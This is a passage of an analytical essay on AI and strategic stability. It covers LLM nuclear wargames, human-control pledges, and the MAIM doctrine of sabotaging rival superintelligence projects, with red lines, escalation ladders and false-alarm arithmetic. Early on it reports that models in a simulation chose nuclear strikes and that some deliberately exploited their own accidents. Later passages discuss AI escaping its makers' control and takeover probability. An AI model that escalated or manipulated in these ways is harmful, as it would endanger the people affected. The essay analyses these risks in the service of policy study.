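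Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one, and only the model whose choice was replaced was told. Three of the all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament came from models facing a deadline, and two of those were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other. Some models decided to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. If a state exploited a real malfunction in this way, later claims of an accident would be harder to believe.

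### From the game to the commander

For a model, playing a president in a game is a different task from advising one. A commander can ask an AI adviser for peaceful options and compare its answer with other advice. Rivera and colleagues reply that operators would also give real military systems goals and background, so simulated play may still reveal risks. That is fair, but it suggests that the operators' wording matters as much as the model. A staff officer who types that the enemy will attack at midnight might get a more aggressive recommendation than one who leaves out the deadline, and the commander might see only the recommendation.

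The rates of nuclear use in these games are therefore unlikely to carry over to real advice, but the models' sensitivity to wording may well. This matters for deterrence because a threat depends on the rival being able to predict what the threatening state will do. If small changes in a prompt alter the advice, even the state's own leaders may struggle to predict what their staff will recommend.

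How much harm a model's bad advice does depends on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials could come to follow a model's suggestions with so little thought that the model effectively makes the decisions. James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argued in 2020 that decision aids would be fundamentally destabilising because they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. His conclusion seems too strong for a tool that only adds to what a commander knows. A model that reminds an angry commander of an innocent explanation for a radar signal could prevent a war. But this benefit also depends on the commander treating the model as one source among several.

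There is some evidence that experts pay too little attention to an AI system's quality. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and found no effect on the rules the teams recommended for using it. With only about 24 teams in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and setting rules for a weapon is a different task from checking its output in an emergency. Settling the matter would require comparing human commanders with and without AI advice, which none of these language-model experiments did.

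### Pledges of human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in a joint document in 2022 to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia was not a party to either statement.

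After Xi met Donald Trump in September 2026, the Chinese account of the meeting said that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that the dialogue and incident-reporting channel announced at the meeting have no means of enforcement or verification.

Wider agreement has been harder to reach. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a report from the Russian outlet Pravda.Ru that warrants caution. The same report, citing the South China Morning Post, said that Russia, China and the United States were seeking a joint pledge on human control at a summit in Shenzhen.

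On 19 November 2026 the three presidents issued a declaration there reaffirming that a nuclear war should never be fought, according to *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists agreement on nuclear war, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and limits on international courts, but not on human control of AI.

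The existing pledges cover the decision to use nuclear weapons but mostly don't cover the steps before it. A government could let AI detect an attack, identify its source and recommend a response, then give an officer two minutes to approve the launch, and still claim to have kept its pledge. Jiang wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the same phrase for very different arrangements. Sisson goes beyond nuclear launches and wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Neither government has endorsed these ideas.

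Another proposal, published in War on the Rocks, is based on the regulation of civil nuclear power. States would set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and show that each combination of AI and other systems stays below it. This would at least expose the difference between the two officers in the earlier table, both of whom count as human control. But engineers can't measure such a small probability directly, and their estimates would depend on assumptions about sensors and human behaviour that no state wants to reveal to its rivals. Physical barriers are easier to inspect in principle. Pravda.Ru mentions one-way data links, through which an AI system could send analysis to a command centre but could not access the launch controls.

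### Launch, advice, targeting and warning

Automating defences such as missile interceptors strengthens deterrence at the lowest risk. Faster interceptors deter by denial, which doesn't depend on a leader's willingness to retaliate. A false alarm usually wastes an interceptor rather than starting a war, although RAND points to past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets.

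Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons would have the worst possible consequences if it went wrong, and it would add little credibility for most nuclear powers. Pravda.Ru reports that none has done so. In an interview for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and giving nuclear operations lower priority. The more pressing risks are therefore in the use of AI for advice, targeting and warning.

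Advice is the least urgent of these while leaders have days to decide, because they can question it and consult other people. Target selection matters more, since AI has already worked at a scale in the war with Iran that leaves little time for checking. In a conventional war, software could select a missile base without recognising that some of its missiles carried nuclear warheads, and the enemy might take the strike for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. People should review such targets individually, even if this slows the campaign.

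Warning matters most for deterrence between nuclear powers. A false warning can reach a leader who has only minutes to act, and no existing pledge bars governments from relying on AI to generate warnings. Requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor is most effective when the two sensors' errors are independent. If a satellite and a radar each had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm on a given day, both would be wrong on the same day only once in ten billion days. But if the same AI model interpreted the data from both, a single error by the model could cause a false alarm from both.

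## Should states threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence?

Keeping AI out of nuclear launch and warning systems still leaves a state free to build any AI system it likes. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) sets a much earlier red line, during development. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, argue that a state which tries to dominate the world by building superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They also criticise the idea of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because rivals would try to stop it.

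### The argument

The case for MAIM has four steps:

1. Superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage over all the others, or it could escape its makers' control.
2. Rivals cannot accept either outcome, because both threaten their survival.
3. Rivals can sabotage the project before it is complete.
4. A state that understands this expects its bid for dominance to fail, so it does not make one.

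Promises of good behaviour don't solve the problem in the second step, because nobody could make an all-powerful state keep them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.

How much a state should risk to sabotage a rival's project depends on the kind of dominance it fears. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish subnuclear dominance from strategic monopoly. A state with subnuclear dominance would win any war fought without nuclear weapons, but its rivals could still destroy its cities. With a strategic monopoly, it would no longer be deterred by their nuclear weapons either. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres might be a reasonable gamble for a government about to lose its last means of defence. It is a much worse gamble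 for one that expects only to lose the next conventional war, since the attack could start a nuclear one.

Finding every submarine and launcher is so difficult that subnuclear dominance seems the more likely result of a lead in AI. If so, the second step is weakest for the outcome rivals are most likely to face. But outsiders can't tell in advance which kind of dominance a project will produce, and a frightened government may assume the worst.

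The third step has precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default, and it cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyber attacks on the programmes of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states sabotage projects they fear. They are poor evidence for the fourth step, because the threat of sabotage did not stop any of the three governments from starting, and North Korea built its bomb anyway.

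### The ladder and how to keep it steady

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model.
3. Open cyber attacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

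At the last rung, the threat moves from denial to punishment.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. They describe MAIM as the situation great powers will find themselves in anyway, and they propose measures to make it less dangerous.

One proposal is to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyber attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. Covert sabotage conflicts with this, because a developer that blames its own engineers for a failed training run learns nothing about the rival's red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace the sabotage. That is true of deterrence by denial, which only requires the developer to expect failure, but an untraceable attack still can't serve as a warning.

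States could also build large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help rivals tell whether a data centre is being used in a bid for dominance or merely to run chatbots. A state could use the threat of sabotage to demand such inspections.

The most contentious measure is to leave AI projects unhardened against attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to retaliation. If a developer made its networks impregnable, its rivals would lose the milder options on the escalation ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers MAIM to a race, warns that deterrence would then depend on missile attacks alone and become dangerously unstable.

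But a laboratory left vulnerable to foreign saboteurs is also easier to steal from. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists, and weak security makes that harder. Inspections carry less of this risk because the developer can decide whom to let in.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend MAIM to be a temporary measure that allows time for a slower route to superintelligence under international supervision.

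### Preemption instead of retaliation

The name MAIM is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability, but the two work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterred act | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| When the threat is carried out | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
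| Main strike target | The attacker's cities and forces | The AI project |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Both sides' cities | Both sides' AI projects |
| What has to stay safe | Both sides' retaliatory weapons | Both sides' means of sabotage |

The conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the word "retaliatory", but Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a threat of preemption and don't consider this a defect. They think the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid, and that MAD survived even though reality often strained its assumptions. They also hold MAIM to a lower standard, since it only has to last for some years.

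Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, because the Cold War balance rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM requires both sides to be ready to launch one. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had already warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's progress with near paranoia.

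Mazarr's argument is stronger, though it doesn't refute MAIM. A threat of denial can work without second-strike capability. But once MAIM's defenders give up the nuclear analogy, the long nuclear peace is no longer evidence that MAIM would be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja offer American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel. That parallel is not reassuring, because years of sabotage did not persuade Iran to stop, and by 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with it.

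There is also a large difference in what the deterred state stands to lose. MAD threatens far more than any attacker could gain. Sabotage takes away the project, which is also what the developer loses by giving it up voluntarily, as Rehman and colleagues pointed out. To see how much this matters, let B be the gain from dominance, K the resources that sabotage would waste, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. The developer holds back if

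sK > (1 − s)B

If B is 100 and K is 10, s has to exceed 91%. If the developer also fears losing 100 should it fail to get superintelligence first, its gain from success is effectively 200. Then s has to exceed 95%, and few saboteurs could be that sure their sabotage would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't completely stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by persisting. They also suggest tying the threat to especially risky methods, above all intelligence recursion.

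That second suggestion changes the arithmetic a great deal. If slower, human-led research would bring the developer 80 in safety, recursion offers only 20 more and puts the 80 at risk. It is worth trying only if

(1 − s)100 − 10s > 80

so an 18% chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. The developer has to believe that its rivals will leave the slower research alone and won't race ahead themselves. A threat against all advanced AI gives it no such alternative.

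### Delaney's three claims

The best attempt to put numbers on the argument comes from Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the potential saboteur, though he thinks the logic would apply to other pairs of rivals. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), reduces MAIM to three claims and gives his confidence in each:

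1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60%).

By disempowered he means that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will actually operate. The same figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

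| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States presses on | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

The 17% deserves as much attention as the 25%. In those cases China has attacked American AI projects, possibly with missiles, and the United States has decided to continue. Delaney's list of possible attacks adds two to the original ladder: assassinating researchers and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck its electronics.

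Delaney's definitions are slightly inconsistent. He describes the 25% as the chance of a delay of six months or more, but the second claim already includes that delay, so the chance of it is 42% by his figures. The third claim is needed only for the outcome in which the United States gives up. The table also has no row for a threat so convincing that the United States never races and China never attacks, which is what deterrence is supposed to achieve. Delaney mentions that possibility but doesn't give it a separate probability.

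Even so, the reconstruction helps to locate the disagreement. If China were certain that American superintelligence would disempower it, and nothing else changed, the result would rise only to 36%. The rest depends on whether China would be willing to attack and how the United States would respond. In practice, greater certainty about disempowerment would probably also make China more willing to attack, because a government that expects to lose everything will accept more risk.

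### Can a lead of months become decisive?

Mazarr thinks MAIM prepares for a sudden transition that is unlikely to happen. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach different fields at different times. In biology or strategic decision-making, greater intelligence may not bring proportionate gains because causes interact in complicated and random ways. Where it does, scientists would still have to validate the discoveries and factories would have to make the products, which could take years. On this view, there would be no single moment when one state could subjugate the rest.

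Others have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Dumbacher expects AGI to add to existing sources of power, as earlier non-weapon innovations did. CNAS divides the future into phases, such as one state being about to develop AGI or being the only one to have it, but concedes that these may blur together if AGI's arrival is gradual and cannot be observed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI does the research. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. If the United States automated AI research six months before China, and its progress then became ten times as fast, it would be five years of research ahead, measured at the old pace, by the time China automated its own. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), say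 that AI's cyber capabilities double every five months. At that rate, a six-month lead amounts to slightly more than one doubling, but at ten times the pace it amounts to twelve.

But China is only six months behind on the calendar. It will get whatever the United States has half a year later, unless the United States uses the interval to do something irreversible. Building a missile shield in six months is hardly plausible, however clever the design, because somebody has to manufacture and deploy the interceptors. Hacking is more plausible because it needs only software and time. Delaney suggests that the leader could use its advantage to interfere with its rivals' AI development, which would stop them from catching up at all. If a short lead ever becomes decisive, this seems the most likely way. But China would still have its nuclear weapons at first, and it could threaten to use them if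 the sabotage became severe.

It is uncertain how much automation would speed up research. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects it to bring much faster gains within the next year or two (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Fist and colleagues agree that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but find it less clear how much this would accelerate AI's capabilities. A tenfold increase is an assumption that nobody has yet demonstrated.

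Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about superintelligence. That is a good reason to spy on a rival's laboratories and prepare for the worst, but a weaker reason to attack them, because the harm from an attack is large and fairly certain while the danger may be imaginary.

MAIM also works only if the speed of AI progress falls within a certain range. Delaney points out that if progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a transition lasting months to years would leave time to respond. Mazarr's gradual transition would leave more time, but it would remove much of the reason to attack.

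Delaney points out that a state might be almost certain to defeat China and still decide the war isn't worth fighting, for instance if a few Chinese nuclear weapons would survive. In that case China might not be disempowered, but its leaders would be relying on American restraint, which no government will do, according to the second step of the argument.

### Belief and loss of control

Rivals may act on the belief that a lead will be decisive even if the belief is false. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a state that thinks it is losing, rightly or wrongly, may respond in extreme ways. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expectations of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drive an all-out race.

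Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, but he sees little sign so far that either government expects a sudden defeat. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest. Some American statements sound more absolute, though. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes President Trump saying in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI wins". It also cites his executive order on AI, which compared the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

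Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race could try to make China more aware of the dangers of racing. If they succeed and a lead would be decisive, China's threat becomes more serious and the United States may slow down. But if a lead would not be decisive, they will have given China a reason to attack over a danger that did not exist.

The other half of the first step, loss of control, doesn't depend on one country being ahead. A superintelligence that escaped in California would threaten China even if Chinese models were equally advanced. Delaney counts this as a reason for China to act. Christiano believes the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

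However, a government that shares this fear has a reason to slow its own project even without a threat. One that doesn't share it will probably see sabotage as an attempt to hold it back, particularly if the saboteur is building a similar system. Delaney thinks China would have to accept limits on its own AI to make American restraint likely. Russia is a harder case because it has little frontier AI to give up, and so has less to lose from a general campaign of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

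### Is a bid for dominance an act of war?

Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence, not aggression. They argue that a state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, that its rivals are trying to preserve some balance of power, and that pursuing such dominance can be considered an act of war. Few governments see it that way now, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

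Their choice of the word "preemption" depends on this claim. Training a model is not an attack in the ordinary sense, so sabotaging it would normally count as "preventive," the word *Superintelligence Strategy* itself uses. The sabotage counts as preemption only if the attempt to dominate is already an attack.

That might be fair if a government announced that it was building superintelligence to subjugate its rivals. Real projects will be much more ambiguous. A company may train a model to sell software or find drugs, and its government may call the resulting lead a defence against its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend staying competitive in AI alongside deterrence, so each side can describe its own work as competition and the other's as a bid for dominance.

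The American debate already shows this asymmetry. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026) quotes Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, on the options, which include infiltration, cyber attack and, as the last and most dangerous, bombing. The headline reads more like a recommendation than the quoted passages do, but the article raises the reasonable question of whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres.

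Anyone who accepts the self-defence argument has to accept that rivals could also sabotage the United States if it made a comparable bid. Hendrycks and colleagues do accept this, since MAIM is mutual and they addressed their warning about a Manhattan Project to Americans. A government that claims the right to sabotage only for itself is using MAIM's language to protect its own lead. Its rival would then have less reason to comply, because it would expect to lose by doing so.

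### When the threat would be worth making

Delaney separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the judgement that it should. To test the judgement, he compares three scenarios: MAIM leads to a nuclear war, MAIM produces a joint slowdown, or the United States races to superintelligence without interference. The choice between them depends on how bad the war would be, how much the slowdown would improve the odds of a safe system, and how much one values a future that the United States and China share.

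Let a be the chance that superintelligence turns out safe after a race, and A the chance after a slowdown. Let V be the value of a safe future shared with China, where a safe future under American dominance is worth 100. If the threat leads to nuclear war with probability w, and the war is worth nothing, the threat is better than the race when

(1 − w)AV > 100a

Suppose that a is 50%, as in Christiano's coin flip, and that the shared future is worth 90. If a slowdown raises the chance of safety from 50% to 80%, the threat is worth making as long as w is below about 31%. If it raises the chance only to 60%, w has to stay below about 7%. Disagreements about MAIM may therefore be mainly about what researchers could do with the extra time.

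The comparison understates the danger of racing, because a race could itself start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, such as poor intelligence about a rival's progress. If an uninterrupted race carried a 20% risk of nuclear war, the limit on w in the first example would rise from 31% to 44%.

States have an alternative to both racing and threatening sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their societies harder to harm. If that would produce a slower and safer transition with less risk of war, threatening sabotage could be the wrong policy even if it is better than racing.

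## At what level of capability should the threat be triggered?

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to decide how far the project may go before carrying out the threat. In the earlier example, an 18% chance of successful sabotage was enough to deter a developer from intelligence recursion, as long as the developer believed its rivals would leave slower research alone. That belief is reasonable only if both sides can tell recursion from slower research. If the state draws its red line too late, the rival may finish before anyone responds, but if it draws the line too early, it threatens ordinary cloud computing.

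MIRI's checklist has three conditions for a red line: the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor it, and that state can communicate it clearly. A useful line must also spare harmless projects, so that developers who comply are safe. The table compares five candidate lines, roughly in the order a project would reach them.

| Red line | Can outsiders see it? | Can a state define it clearly? | Do only dangerous projects cross it? |
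| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip production or large data centres | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Size of a training run | Partly, and better with the operator's records | Yes, as a number of operations | No |
| Dangerous capabilities shown in tests | Only with the developer's help, until release | Partly | Partly, since general models acquire them too |
| Intelligence recursion | With difficulty | Partly, since autonomy comes in degrees | Mostly |
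| Use in an attack | Usually, but only afterwards | Yes | Yes |

### Intelligence recursion and its speed

The proposers of MAIM favour setting the threshold at recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates recursion with a developer that runs 10,000 copies of an AI system, each doing AI research at 100 times human pace. In theory, the copies do the work of a million researchers.

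Progress would not become a million times faster, because experiments need compute and some tasks would still have to wait for people. Suppose that AI does a share f of the work in almost no time, while the rest continues at the old pace. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If AI does half of the work, the pace doubles. At 90% the pace is ten times what it was, and at 99% a hundred times. Automating the first half of the work therefore raises the pace much less than automating the last few per cent. This supports treating full automation as the dangerous step, but it also means that a rival could have little time to respond once a developer reaches full automation.

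### Would a rival notice in time?

David Abecassis objects in his MIRI essay that the deployment of automated researchers is about the latest point at which a state could act, because only a short step separates acceptable uses of AI, such as autonomous programming, from a decisive advantage. Suppose that a state needs six weeks to notice a recursion, four to decide what to do and two to carry out the sabotage. A recursion that takes six months would leave the state about 14 weeks to spare, but one that takes a month would finish about eight weeks before the sabotage.

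Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold is less confident. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. The need to run experiments on a limited stock of chips favours the longer estimates, but nobody has observed a recursion, and a state that plans on having months could have far less time.

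Abecassis also expects developers to approach the line gradually. AI's contribution to research grows a little with each model, so there may be no single day when the work becomes fully autonomous. A company could keep one employee to approve every new design and call the research human-led. These are salami tactics again, though the company may not be trying to evade anything.

A developer may not even be trying to automate AI research. A model that programs better than any before it will probably be better at AI research too, whatever its developer intended. A foreign government has to judge the developer's aims and the model's capabilities from outside. Abecassis adds that even developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can improve after training, when people give it better tools and instructions.

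Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat needs a red line that the state can monitor, and the state can monitor it only with the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. He thinks the state could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but this would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, and he thinks it has no precedent.

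States have a partial way out of this circle because spies can learn something without inspections. A threat based on their reports might win limited access, which would make the next threat more precise. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a similar path, from what each state can do alone to international verification. They add that if recursion proves too late a line, the same inspections would let states enforce earlier ones. But states would be making their first threats of sabotage when their information was worst.

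### The case for an ambiguous line

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to work as a threshold. They expect governments to clarify their red lines through regular talks or, if talks fail, through mild sabotage to show the rival that it has gone too far.

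A state can be vague about its response and still deter, as the United States tries to do over Taiwan, but it has to be fairly clear about what it forbids. The power grid is only a partial parallel, because an attacker knows that it is attacking a grid and is unsure only how much damage the United States would tolerate. An AI developer may not know that it is doing anything forbidden, since the same work can improve a product and automate research. The grid's safety is also weak evidence that a vague threshold deters, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Judges can settle what "reasonable" means in a given case, but two nuclear powers have no such judge.

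### What Anthropic's figures show

The recursion line can already be applied to real figures. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. The two findings are compatible because, even if Claude had done that 26% instantly, the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Doubling the pace would require Claude to do 50% of the work instantly.

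Claude worked under human supervision, so Anthropic had not reached recursion. Predicting when it would is harder. If the share kept rising linearly, it would reach 100% in early 2028. On an S-shaped curve through the same two figures, it would pass 90% around February 2027. Two figures are too few to tell which curve is right, or whether the last tasks will be much harder to automate than the first.

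A foreign government would also have to trust the figures. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, and outsiders know the result because the company chose to publish it. If a rival threatened sabotage once the figure reached 50%, a company would have a strong reason to understate it or not report it.

The pace of AI progress is harder to manipulate than the share of research done by AI, but it is a poor warning sign because researchers need time to confirm that a change in pace has lasted. More chips can also raise the pace without any automation. Records of who approves experiments might work better. If AI agents started using most of a company's research compute without a person's approval, that would be much closer to recursion than AI doing a high share of the work under supervision, and the company's computer logs would record the change. Other states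 could check this only if they had access to the logs and reason to think them genuine.

### Earlier lines at chips and data centres

Abecassis would avoid many of these problems by setting the trigger earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of compute that frontier AI requires. Outsiders can monitor both much more easily than they can judge a model's autonomy. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves note that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. A threat at this stage would aim to prevent advanced AI altogether, and Abecassis concedes that it would delay some of the technology's benefits.

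It would also threaten many people who have no interest in superintelligence. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. China and the United States already have large data centres, so a threat against building the first one would come too late. A demand to dismantle the existing ones would be compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

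Counting a rival's chips and data centres can also give a badly misleading picture of its progress. Arnold lists new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data as equally important but far less visible signs. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose developers spent considerably less than American companies did on frontier models. Officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. R1 still needed specialised chips, however, so it does not show that a rival could reach the frontier without large amounts of compute.

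The United States already tries to deny China advanced chips without threatening to attack anything. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. A new rule also restricted chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. A threshold that counted only the data centres in a country's own territory would miss this rented capacity. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China was placing few orders for the H200 because it was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, Washington will no longer be able to use sales records to count its chips.

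### The size of a training run

A limit on the compute used in a single training run would not affect most data centres. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain size, and may not start one without monitoring. A large run needs many chips, a lot of power and extensive coordination, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished.

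Daley regards compute as a temporary proxy for capability. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with a quarter as many, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the later model. Governments could lower the threshold each year, but they would have to inspect more and more ordinary projects. Developers can also split a training run between companies or countries so that each part stays below the threshold. And reasoning models can gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

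### Dangerous capabilities and use in an attack

A threshold based on test results would address capabilities directly. According to Abecassis, an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyber attack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. These are more specific than AGI, but a rival cannot test an unreleased model. The developer can, though it might stop testing too early or choose easy tests. OpenAI has already rated one of its models "Critical" for hacking, so a threshold based on cyber attack capability might already have been met.

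The last candidate, a threat against using AI in an attack, has the clearest trigger. But as in the earlier cases of nuclear forces and cyber conflict, a state might no longer be able to retaliate after the attack. It could instead try to act just before an attack, when the rival installs a model in its weapons, but it would then have to know what the model will do.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the difficulty of verifying a model's behaviour with a problem under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart through physical measurements, but they have no comparable way to establish whether a model in a command centre will plan fuel deliveries or recommend a first strike, and the same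 model may do both.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even a well-defined line can produce a surprising number of mistakes. Suppose that 5% of a rival's projects cross it, and that intelligence catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 cross the line and 45 of them set off an alarm. So do 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is true is

P(crossed | alarm) = 45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

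A state that attacked after every alarm would hit two harmless projects for each dangerous one, and would still miss five dangerous projects.

The state could wait for confirmation from a second source. If that source had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, 81% of the alarms confirmed by both sources would be true, but the state would miss between nine and ten dangerous projects instead of five. The mistakes also might not be independent, because a rival could plant false documents that mislead both the state's spies and its hackers.

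A government that thinks its survival is at stake might attack rather than wait, even knowing that the alarm is probably false. Let H be what it expects to lose by ignoring a real bid for dominance, and S what it expects to lose by attacking a harmless project. With a 32% chance that the alarm is true, an attack looks worthwhile once H is more than about 2.1 times S, and such a government will put H far higher than that. Arnold fears that this would feed a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and so tries to attack first.

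False alarms also weaken the threat because they reduce how much a developer lowers its risk of attack by complying. If every alarm leads to an attack, a developer that respects the line has a 10% chance of being hit and one that crosses it has a 90% chance, so complying lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. With poorer intelligence, 60% of violators and 40% of everyone else might be flagged. Complying would then lower the risk by only 20 points, and the threatened damage would have to be four times as large to have the same effect.

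Arnold gives several reasons to expect poor intelligence about a rival's AI progress. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at many sites, as are others in allied countries. China probably has an easier time spying because American laboratories are open and badly secured. Chinese companies have close ties to a secretive state, though many of them publish their models. Either government might also spread false information to make its progress look slower.

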